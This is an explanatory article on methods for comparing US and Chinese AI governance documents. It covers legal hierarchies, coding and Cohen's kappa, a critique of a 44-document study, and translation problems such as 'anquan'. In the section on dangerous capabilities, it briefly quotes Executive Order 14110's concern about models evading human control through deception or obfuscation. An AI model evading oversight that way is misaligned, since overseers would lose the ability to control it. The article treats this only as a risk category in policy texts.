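# Comparing AI governance documents across the United States and China: methods, pitfalls and translation problems

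## What is compared, and how texts are coded

AI governance documents are texts in which governments and companies set out how people may build, sell and use artificial intelligence. They include laws, ministry rules, technical standards, national plans and the safety policies of AI developers. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have each produced many of these documents, and a small field of research compares the two sets.

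One reason to compare the two countries' documents is diplomacy. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses documents from both countries to find subjects that American and Chinese officials could usefully discuss. Regulators and company lawyers have a more practical reason, because a firm that sells an AI service in both countries has to meet both sets of rules. Researchers also read Chinese texts to forecast policy. According to CIRSD, a policy institute, mainstream international debate largely ignored Chinese technology policy ten years ago. Analysts now often publish translations within days of a document's release, partly to work out which measures may come next.

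A comparison usually produces a claim about the two countries, for instance that both worry about unreliable systems. *China's AI Policies*, a draft overview by yjernite, contrasts American reliance on voluntary commitments and on lawsuits after harm has occurred with China's use of state direction and its practice of adapting the law in advance. Such claims may well be right, but a researcher has to derive them from texts, which means deciding which texts to include and how much weight to give a ministry's rule relative to a company's pledge.

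### The Chinese ladder of authority

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, sets the rank of most Chinese legal texts in the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The constitution ranks highest, and no other text may contravene it. Laws, which the NPC or its Standing Committee passes, rank next, followed by the regulations of the State Council (the central government's cabinet) and then departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue. The President signs the order promulgating a law, the Premier signs for a State Council regulation, and the head of the department signs for a departmental rule.

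Texts at all three levels address AI. The NPC's Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to the Library of Congress, in *China* (2026), the amended law took effect on 1 January 2026, has a new Article 20 on AI and affirms state support for developing the technology. The State Council's 2024 regulations on network data security cover data for training generative AI. The central text on generative AI is a departmental rule, the Interim Measures of July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and generative AI, issued the measures with six other agencies.

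A departmental rule is binding, but under Article 91 of the Legislation Law a ministry may make one only to carry out a law or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Without such a basis, the rule may not add to people's duties or cut back their rights. Chinese AI rules therefore tend to open by listing the higher texts they are based on, and a researcher who codes a rule without those texts loses part of its legal meaning.

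Lower-ranking normative documents are far more numerous. Horsley, in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, cites a conservative estimate that there are millions of them. Government bodies issue these documents publicly under their statutory powers. The documents are generally binding, but the Legislation Law does not govern them. Chinese courts cannot review them directly, but a person who sues over a particular agency act can ask the court to check the document behind it.

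The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rank at this lower level. The CAC and three other agencies issued these labelling measures by notice, without the signed order that Article 96 requires for a departmental rule. Yet their Chinese title uses the same word for "measures", *banfa*, as the generative AI rule. Titles are generally a poor guide to a document's legal rank. Even some statutes are titled "decision", "regulations" or "measures", according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature.

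Technical standards form a separate category. The prefix GB marks a mandatory national standard and GB/T a recommended one. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), or GB 45438-2025, is mandatory and sets the technical form of the labels. GB/T 42888-2023, on assessing the security of machine learning, is formally voluntary, though regulators may rely on such standards in practice. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, also publishes practice guides, which the law firm Morrison Foerster classes as practical guidance rather than binding regulation.

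Communist Party decisions fall outside the Legislation Law and politically outrank everything it covers. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee adopted a decision at its Third Plenum that calls for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. According to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), the decision also describes lawmaking as led by Party committees, with people's congresses playing the principal role. Brookings' *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era* (2019) traces a longer effort under Xi Jinping to write the Party's leadership into law.

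A company cannot determine its duties from a Party decision, but officials cite such decisions as their mandate. The head of the CAC's technology bureau presented the labelling system as an important step in carrying out the Third Plenum decision (Geopolitechs, *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). This is an official's framing, so it is limited evidence of the rules' history. Inside Privacy (2025) traces the labelling duties to regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, all of which predate the Party's decision.

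### The American ladder

An act of Congress binds everyone it covers, provided it is consistent with the Constitution. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Federal agencies write rules, such as the Commerce Department's export controls on advanced AI chips, under powers that Congress has given them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch.

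Guidance has less force. Agencies use it to explain how they read the law, as the Federal Trade Commission did in 2023 when it advised companies on exaggerated claims about AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes voluntary frameworks for firms, including the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework.

US states also pass laws, and a state law binds people and firms in that state unless federal law overrides it. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. One of them, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to build hidden disclosures into their systems' output. Bills have no force until a legislature passes them. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state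 laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives to let federal law override state AI laws for three years.

China has unfinished legislation as well. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports a plan to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Chinese academics have written their own drafts of such a law, which have no official standing.

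| China | AI example | United States | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Third Plenum decision, 2024 | (none) | |
| Law of the NPC or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Statute | Take It Down Act, 2025 |
| State Council regulation | Network data security regulations, 2024 | Executive order | Order against state AI laws, 2025 |
| Departmental rule | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Agency rule | Export controls on AI chips |
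| Lower-ranking normative document | Labelling measures, 2025 | Agency guidance | Advice on AI claims, 2023 |
| Mandatory standard | GB 45438-2025 | (no general counterpart) | |
| Recommended standard | GB/T 42888-2023 | Voluntary framework | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| Plan or opinions | 15th Five-Year Plan; "AI Plus" opinions, 2025 | (no exact counterpart) | |
| (no exact counterpart) | | State law | California's AI Transparency Act |
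| Draft law | Comprehensive AI law, in preparation | Bill | House proposal on state laws, 2026 |

The rows are ordered only roughly by force, and two texts in the same row may have little else in common.

### Plans and executive orders

A Chinese five-year plan can fit the rows badly. On 12 March 2026 the NPC approved the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. On the same day, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), it adopted a law on how the state draws up and carries out such plans. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) wrote that the draft established the Party's overall leadership over planning in law. According to China Policy's *Two Sessions*, Zhou Guangquan, a deputy director of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, argues that the law strictly subordinates local and sectoral plans to the national one.

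So the plan is an instruction to officials at every level, approved by the legislature and now backed by a statute. It is still a weak basis for saying that China "requires" something of AI companies, because a company's duties normally come from the laws and rules that follow. An American president can publish a national AI strategy, but Congress does not vote on it and state legislatures do not have to follow it. Classifying the Chinese plan as legislation therefore overstates its effect on firms, while grouping it with a White House strategy understates its effect on government.

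China's "opinions" raise a similar difficulty. The State Council, China's cabinet, uses them to tell lower levels of government what to work on, but the English word suggests a view that readers may accept or reject. One example is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, issued in August 2025 to spread AI through nearly every industry by 2035.

An executive order takes effect without a vote in Congress, so it is quick to issue and to cancel. President Biden's 2023 order on AI imposed reporting duties on developers of the largest models, for which he needed an existing statute, the Defense Production Act. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. His own order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried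 to block state AI regulations* (2026). The nearest Chinese equivalent would be a State Council decision or opinion. But Chinese provinces are subordinate to the State Council, and no rival party takes office and withdraws the previous government's documents.

### Coding, step by step

Coding means assigning passages or whole documents to defined categories so that a researcher can count and compare them. A researcher might use it to find out whether the United States and China take the same approach to labelling AI-made content.

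The first step is to choose the corpus, the set of documents to study. Ready-made lists can repeat some documents and omit others. The index in zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* holds 40 Chinese documents from 2017 to 2026, two of which are scholars' drafts. The rules on generative AI, labelling and human-like chatbots each appear twice, once as a draft for comment and once in final form. The index includes no laws of the National People's Congress (NPC). Counting mentions of labelling across the 40 entries would therefore count some duties twice and miss the Cybersecurity Law.

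**2. The unit of analysis** is the piece of text that receives a code, which can be a word, a passage, an article of a law or a whole document. If three of a plan's 60 passages concern labelling, coding the whole document counts the plan as one text that addresses labelling, the same as a regulation entirely about labelling. Coding by passage shows that labelling takes up 5 percent of the plan's passages. AGORA, a coded archive of AI laws and policies run from Georgetown University, was built around whole documents, so Siddiqui and colleagues had to adapt its categories before applying them to passages.

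**3. Writing the codebook.** The codebook lists the categories with definitions and examples. A usable entry might read: "Content labelling: any passage that asks a provider to mark AI-made text, images, audio or video, whether visibly or in hidden data. Include watermarks. Exclude duties to explain how an algorithm ranks content." The borderline cases matter most because two careful readers will disagree about them. The word "asks" in this entry covers both legal duties and polite requests. A second code for force (required, recommended, merely mentioned) would separate them.

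**4. Code the texts.** Coders then read the corpus and apply the codebook. For example, Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* files China's labelling measures under the policy area "design and testing standards", the instrument "design requirement" and the concern "transparency". AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) describes the same text as an enacted document that applies mainly to the private sector. Both descriptions are defensible, but a search for "transparency" would group the measures with quite different documents than a search for "private sector" would.

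**5. Check agreement.** At least two people code the same sample independently, and the researcher measures how often they reach the same result.

**6. Comparison.** The researcher compares the countries only at this step. Comparing counts can give the opposite result from comparing shares. For example, if 40 of 400 passages in the Chinese texts and 20 of 100 in the American texts are about labelling, China has twice as many such passages but half the share (10% against 20%).

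### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement flatters coders, because two people who guessed would still agree some of the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a hypothetical example, two coders each read the same 100 passages and decide whether to mark each one "security". Coder A marks 30, coder B marks 25, and 20 passages have marks from both.

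| | B: security | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: security** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: other** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Of the 100 passages, the coders agree on the 20 that both marked "security" and the 65 that neither did, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each coder kept the same overall rate but marked passages at random. Both would choose "security" with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and "other" with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, for a total of 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625, which means the coders achieved five eighths of the agreement available beyond chance. On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", though the cut-offs are only a convention.

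Percent agreement can be misleading for rare categories. If two coders each mark only 5 passages in 100 and have just one of them in common, they still agree on 92 passages. Chance agreement is then 0.905, and kappa falls to about 0.16. A study could therefore accurately report 92 percent agreement on a category that its coders could hardly recognise. This matters for work on AI because some of the most interesting topics, such as loss of human control over a system, may take up only a few sentences in a long document.

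Coders can also have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two people trained together can make the same mistake, and two people who read the same English translation will both rely on the translator's choices. A single kappa for the whole corpus may hide poor agreement on the Chinese texts behind good agreement on the English ones.

### Equivalence

Equivalence means that a category or word has the same meaning in both languages and both legal systems. Without it, researchers can count consistently and still compare different things. The best-known example is *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", but other words and categories raise the same problem.

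The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for exploring paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, notes that a translator could write either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and that the Chinese term does not necessarily carry the connotations of the English "AGI". A coder looking for "AGI ambitions" would find one in the first translation but might not in the second. The labelling measures pose a similar but milder problem. Their title refers to "identifying" content in one English translation and "labeling" it in another, and a coder could mistake the first for a rule about detection.

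Translation can also lose meaning when it turns two Chinese words into one English word. *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) compares three drafts of the planning law with the final text. Article 1 uses *jianquan* in the first two drafts and *wanshan* in the third to describe what the state is to do to its system of economic governance. Translators commonly write "improve" for both, so an English reader could miss the change.

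Categories for institutions need the same test as words. Digital Policy Alert codes the labelling measures as the work of the "executive" branch, and an American reader will think of an agency under an elected president. But the CAC, one of the four agencies that issued the measures, is also the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body. The database's own reference to the official notice gives both names. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) describes another example, the State Cryptography Administration, which may issue binding rules even though it is a Party entity with only a nominal state identity. "Executive" is a workable label for such bodies if the codebook explains what it covers in each country.

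To limit translation problems, coders can work from the original languages, using a codebook that gives an example from each. A second translator can turn a translated passage back into Chinese to check whether the original term reappears. Where a category has no counterpart in the other system, coders should leave the cell empty.

### Content, force and practice

What a text says, what force it has and what people do under it are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. China's labelling regime, for example, requires providers to attach both explicit labels, which users can perceive, and implicit labels, which are embedded in the file's data. A coder can establish that requirement from the text alone.

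The regime's force comes from several documents. The measures are a lower-ranking normative document, but they rest on the Cybersecurity Law and earlier departmental rules, and a mandatory standard accompanies them. Force can also change after publication. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, examine the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC released in September 2025. The framework is not binding, and they liken it to NIST's, but they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would. Two steps by TC260 give this expectation some support. It published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out the first version four months after that version's release, and ten days after the second version's release it invited organisations to help write a standard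 for grading AI risks. A coder who marked both countries' frameworks "voluntary" would be correct at the time but might be wrong about China a year later.

Evidence of practice has to come from outside the rules, in enforcement records, company products and press reports. When the labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, Caixin Global (2025) reported that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin and other firms had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. The CAC had already begun a three-month national campaign in April, whose targets, according to the law firm Linklaters (2025), included non-compliant AI products, poor management of training data and AI-generated rumours. These reports show that firms and officials were active, but neither the reports nor any coding of the rules can show what share of AI-made posts still circulates without a label.

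## A study of 44 American and Chinese documents

Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 American and Chinese documents to find topics for dialogue between the two countries. They coded the documents passage by passage and graded how closely the two sides agreed on each risk and each approach to governance. They also published how many documents came from each type of issuer, so readers can work out how far the grades depend on the choice of texts.

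Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) produced two versions of the study. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, written for policymakers, is dated 20 January 2025, and an academic version followed at a conference that June. The researchers gathered the documents in April 2024 and finished analysing them by the end of June 2024.

### Choosing the documents

The government texts came from Digital Policy Alert's database and a 2023 report on the state of AI safety in China by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on the subject. Because Concordia's report was about safety and the authors name no equivalent report for the United States, the Chinese government texts may lean further towards safety than Chinese AI policy as a whole does.

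The company documents in the study are mostly papers that developers release with a new model. The American ones are model cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Model cards describe a model's abilities and the tests its developer ran. Because the Chinese industry is less concentrated, the study covers more firms there, and it adds some white papers in which companies explain how they apply national rules. The study justifies using company texts to examine national policy on the ground that firms testify at hearings, sit on standards bodies, exchange staff with government and publish frameworks that anticipate regulation.

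Most of the documents date from 2023 or later. The study goes back to 2021 where material was scarce, chiefly for Chinese companies, and includes a few older texts that still shape policy, such as China's rules on recommendation algorithms. It covers only national documents, except for two widely discussed proposals for a Chinese AI law. It leaves out international declarations, think-tank reports and court decisions because its purpose was to examine how each country sets out its priorities for a domestic audience.

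These rules affect the two countries unequally. Excluding documents below the national level removes both Beijing's municipal policies and California's statutes, but it removes more law on the American side because the states have so much independent power. The domestic-audience rule also fits some of the Chinese model papers poorly, since Chinese developers often publish them in English for researchers abroad.

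### Coding and grading

Researchers coded each document line by line using the adapted AGORA categories. If a passage described a risk and proposed a remedy, they coded it for both and made a separate entry for each category. If the paper's totals for "quotes" count entries, a sentence with several codes may appear in them more than once.

For each category, the authors then set the American quotes beside the Chinese ones and chose a grade.

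| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | Consistent agreement between the two countries |
| Moderate | Partial alignment, with notable divergences |
| Weak | Fundamental differences in understanding or emphasis |

On risks, Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap in concerns about transparency (users cannot see how an algorithm works) and unreliable systems. On governance, they found overlap at these levels in the view that groups outside government should help shape policy and in support for using AI itself to improve safety. They also describe moderate overlap on "governance development", roughly the preparation of further rules, but their summary table omits that category, so counting grades in the table gives a slightly different total from counting them in the text.

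The policy version makes four recommendations based on the findings. The two governments should discuss national-security matters, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities from non-state actors. Governments and companies should discuss technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Industry groups should include Chinese firms, particularly in work on content provenance, or ways of showing where a picture or text came from. Finally, the authors think Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts, suit newer ideas about safety.

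### Dangerous capabilities, from passage to grade

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the model escaped control. On the American side, an important passage comes from the order that President Biden signed in October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), usually called Executive Order 14110. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly applicable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition offers three examples:

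- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

A coder working line by line can mark that definition as a statement of risk. Later, the order directs NIST to start work on benchmarks for auditing harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. That passage needs a governance code as well as a risk code, because it prescribes testing.

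The other half of the comparison covers company documents. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), *Promising Topics* found that American labs defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese labs acknowledged the practice but had not systematically adopted it. This fits the study's definition of moderate overlap, in which the two sides are partly aligned but notably different. The policy paper recommends the subject for talks between the two governments.

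The grade leaves out so much detail that an optimist could take it to mean that both countries recognise the danger, and a pessimist that only one of them tests for it. The same quotes support both readings. The evidence also doesn't fully support the conclusion. A model paper that reports no dangerous-capability tests shows only that the company published none. The contrast between the labs concerns what companies do, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials would want to discuss.

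Newer documents might well change the grade. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an observation by the AI Frontiers project that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations of frontier risks have come closer to American and British ones and use some of the same methods. Adding those evaluations to the corpus would give it at least one Chinese developer that tests for frontier risks as well as acknowledging them. Whether that would be enough for a grade of "strong" depends on how many developers must agree before the agreement counts as "consistent".

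### Whose words the quotes are

The corpus contains about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, though the numbers of quotes are closer.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 30 | 14 |
| Quotes | 241 | 189 |
| Quotes per document | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| Quotes from companies and "other" issuers | 159 (66%) | 26 (14%) |
| Quotes from the executive branch | (no exact counterpart) | 161 (85%) |
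| All remaining quotes | 82 (34%) | 2 (1%) |

Siddiqui and colleagues discuss the imbalance in documents and point out that the quotes are "relatively balanced", but this is true only of the total number from each country. Two thirds of the Chinese quotes come from outside the state and the Party, while more than five sixths of the American ones come from the president and federal agencies. The study therefore largely compares what Chinese companies write about AI with what the Biden administration wrote about it.

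The paper never defines "other". The only texts it describes that fit neither the government nor the company group are the two proposals for a Chinese AI law, which probably make up at least part of the category on the Chinese side. If so, some of the "Chinese" evidence is what academics hoped the state would adopt.

The mix of sources can make two countries look different even when each type of issuer has the same priorities in both. Suppose that in both countries one in five quotes from companies and "other" issuers concerns reliability, against one in twenty quotes from government. With the study's mix of sources, reliability would make up about 15 percent of the Chinese quotes and 7 percent of the American ones, and a reader would conclude that China cares twice as much about it.

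The authors graded overlap by judgement and did not compare percentages, so this error would not directly affect their results. But the mix of documents still determines which quotes the graders saw. In a category where Chinese companies write a lot and Chinese ministries write little, a grader sees plenty of Chinese concern and may judge that it matches an American executive order. That match would mislead someone preparing for talks with the Chinese foreign ministry, because the concern comes mostly from companies.

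One remedy is to grade each category twice, once with government texts alone and once with company texts alone. The government comparison would have 163 American quotes and 82 Chinese ones, and the company comparison would have 26 American quotes and up to 159 Chinese ones. Some categories would probably have too few quotes to grade, a shortage that is hidden when grades are based on the whole corpus.

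Chinese company texts carry more information about state policy than comparable American texts do. A white paper on how a firm complies with the rules on generative AI reflects what regulators asked of the firm, but it covers only the rules the firm chose to write about, and it also serves as advertising.

### Agreement without a statistic

The study reports no kappa or other measure of inter-coder agreement because the researchers considered qualitative coding inherently interpretive. They relied instead on their expertise and on joint review. Coders flagged passages they were unsure of for the team to discuss, and an editor checked samples from across the corpus. For the grades, two authors independently categorised each case of overlap and settled their differences by discussion.

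Many qualitative researchers work this way, and discussion has an advantage over a statistic alone because it makes people state their reasons. The argument from interpretation is less convincing, because kappa measures whether two people interpret a text alike, so readers have more reason to want it when a task is more interpretive.

The two authors who graded independently must also have had the data to calculate kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If they had graded 24 categories, used each of the three grades equally often and agreed on 16, they would have been expected to agree on 8 by chance. Kappa would then be (0.667 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.5, a middling result that should make readers wary of treating "strong" and "moderate" as clearly separate. If they had agreed on 22, kappa would be about 0.88. The published grades would look the same in both cases because the two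 authors then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

The coding of passages has weaker checks than the grading. The paper does not describe any sample of passages that two people coded separately. An editor who reviews a colleague's codes can already see the colleague's answers and tends to accept any that are defensible. The editor is also more likely to catch a wrong code than to notice a passage that nobody coded, and a missed passage can make it look as if one country's documents don't address a subject.

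### Original languages and English references

Siddiqui and colleagues stress that researchers fluent in both languages read the documents in the original. Their reference list cites English translations of several Chinese texts, but this is not evidence that anyone coded from a translation. A paper for an English-speaking audience has to quote in English, and citing translations gives readers a version they can follow.

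Translation problems make the coding harder to check. The paper quotes the Third Plenum decision in English, including its aim "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". "Safety" here translates the ambiguous word *anquan*, and an English reader cannot tell whether the coder considered its other meanings. The decision dates from July 2024, after the authors had completed their analysis, so they must have added the quotation while writing up, and it doesn't show how they read the 44 documents. A table of the coded passages, with each Chinese original beside its translation, would let readers check the coding.

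### Reporting only the overlap

The study grades all the categories but discusses only those with strong or moderate overlap, because these are "the most promising directions for future bilateral dialogues". Categories with weak overlap appear only in the summary table. In the policy version, Siddiqui and colleagues also set aside topics that would be too sensitive or that are tied to existing tensions between the countries.

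Discussing only areas of overlap is sensible for a list of dialogue topics, but readers who treat the list as a description of how similar the two countries are will probably overestimate the similarity. They also learn little about what lies behind a weak grade, which can mean that the two governments hold opposite views or that one of them has written nothing on the subject. Diplomats would handle these cases very differently, and one government's silence on a subject may even be a good reason to discuss it.

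The study cites an earlier comparison by Giardini and Fritz (2024), which gives an idea of what falls outside the study's scope. They found that the two countries align on algorithmic discrimination and cybersecurity. They also found that the United States tends to prohibit certain practices while China licenses certain systems, and that the two countries moderate online content by different standards.

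The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, suggest that issues the study sets aside can determine how a meeting goes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. The talks made little progress, even though both governments had already expressed some shared concerns by signing the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on the risks of AI. The American delegation could not have learned from a study of shared concerns that the Chinese side would focus on export controls.

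### The rescission of Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the date on the policy version of the study. The American side of the comparison relied heavily on that order, which the study describes as a rich source of quotes and a "critical piece" of American AI policy. AGORA now marks the order as defunct. Most comparisons from 2023 and 2024 have the same problem, because the order was the most detailed federal statement on AI at the time. Any claim in them that "the United States requires" something needs checking against its source.

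In the academic version, Siddiqui and colleagues respond that American interests stayed much the same, though they concede that the tone had changed and quote Vice President Vance's remark that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Trump's first administration used NIST to compete with China in international standards bodies, and Biden's stayed engaged with standards. Controls on semiconductors began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. Both administrations kept high-level channels to Beijing open, and Trump's second administration had at that point retained the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

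Most of this is persuasive about foreign policy but irrelevant to the grades, which concern what each side's texts contain about transparency, reliability or dangerous capabilities. Standards, chips and diplomatic channels affect whether talks can happen. To assess the grades, a reader needs to know what replaced the order, and only the point about the institute bears directly on them.

That point has held up reasonably well. The body is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, and this testing began under the Biden administration. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted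 models.

A fuller test came on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. That description seems inconsistent with CAISI's earlier agreements, though it may be right about the White House itself. The two orders overlap in subject but differ in almost every detail a coder would record.

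| | Order 14110 (2023, rescinded) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Dual-use foundation models" | "Covered frontier models" |
| Capabilities of concern | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evading human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| How a model qualifies | Published definition | Decision by the director of the National Security Agency, using classified benchmarks |
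| What developers do | Report to government, under the Defense Production Act | May give government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Licensing | No licence required | Expressly rules out a mandatory licence |
| Workers and civil rights | Two of eight guiding principles | Absent |

If a researcher replaced the old order with the new one and repeated the grading, they would still find support for dangerous capabilities in the American texts, but mostly for cyberattacks. Passages on biological weapons and loss of control would have to come from company documents or CAISI's agreements. The researcher could not code the threshold, because the benchmark is classified. Categories such as bias and harm to workers would lose their main American source, and a moderate grade could drop to weak even if the Chinese documents stayed the same.

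In *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("The US issues a new AI executive order"), published on China's official military news site, Wang (王, 2026) describes a similar narrowing and argues that the new order gives up Biden's broader approach to concentrate on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The article also shows why comparisons should start from primary texts. Wang writes in one sentence that the 30-day review comes after a model's release and in the next, as the order provides, that it comes before the developer shares the model with partners.

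An update based on the June order would soon have gone out of date too. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the government has completed the voluntary framework the order called for. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House presented a further order and an agreement with industry on 29 September 2026. A comparison of the two countries therefore needs a stated cut-off date and a record of each document's status on that date. Readers could then treat the 44-document study as a reasonable account of mid-2024, which is all its corpus can support.

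### Later work

Later researchers have extended the study or asked related questions, but none of the work described here repeats its grading with a new corpus. The closest check on the American sample is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which covers 684 federal documents with major activity between January 2020 and January 2026. By comparison, the study's 14 American texts, some of them from companies, are very few. But the mapping study also found that most documents that mention a risk give only limited detail about it. This partly supports the decision to read a few long texts closely, though it does not show whether the study chose the right ones.

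Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, challenge the idea of overlap. They used semantic network analysis, which maps how terms connect to one another in a set of texts, on official documents from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. In their reading, American texts treat AI as a system to optimise through the market, while Chinese texts treat it as social and technical infrastructure for the state to manage, so the two governments apply shared words such as "safety" to different things.

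If they are right, some of the overlap that Siddiqui and colleagues found may be in vocabulary only. Their contrast is very general, however, and governments with different philosophies can still want the same test for the same fault. A coder could check this one category at a time. For reliability, the coder would record what is supposed to be reliable, for whom and against what kind of failure, and then check whether the American and Chinese answers match.

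Researchers who start from political relations reach less hopeful conclusions than the document study. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), written after the change of administration, stresses differences in the two countries' policy statements, such as over the role of the United Nations. It recommends including more scientists in unofficial dialogues and names Britain and Japan as alternative partners if work with China proves impossible.

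The most direct follow-up is a survey that Kimmel, a former American diplomat, conducted before Trump and Xi's next summit, in September. The two leaders had agreed in May 2026 to open government talks on AI safety, and Brookings commented that the June executive order gave the American side something to bring to them. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to score twelve possible topics, some taken from the policy version of the study, from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value.

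Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of productive talks. The other group was more optimistic about nearly everything. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. These are close to the first recommendation of Siddiqui and colleagues. Dangerous capabilities therefore ranked highly among people who know the negotiations, although the documents showed only partial alignment on them. The sample is tiny, however, and Kimmel recruited it through personal contacts and referrals. The former officials in it had all worked for the American side.

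## One Chinese word for safety and security

Guo and Zhang object that the two governments use shared words such as "safety" for different things. This is hard to test because the Chinese word is usually *anquan* (安全), which can mean both "safety" and "security". Chinese writers use it for accident prevention, as in a factory's rules for its machines, and for protection from attackers, as in *wangluo anquan*, the ordinary term for cybersecurity. They also use it for the security of the state, including the Communist Party's hold on power. An English translator has to choose "safety" or "security", and a coder who reads only English then classifies the passage by that choice.

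A white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, uses *anquan* very broadly. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of excerpts titles it "AI Security White Paper". The white paper counts opaque algorithms and biased training data as risks to *anquan*, along with malicious use, structural unemployment and dangers to the political system. It also covers uses of AI that provide *anquan*, such as detecting network intruders, censoring information and monitoring public opinion. Most of this would surprise a reader who expected a paper about either cybersecurity or AI safety. The translation is also inconsistent, with AI serving "public security" in one paragraph and "public safety" in the next.

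### A standard with two English titles

On 29 February 2024 the standards committee TC260 released a set of requirements for generative AI services. The drafters' English title began "Basic security requirements", but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, titled its translation *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

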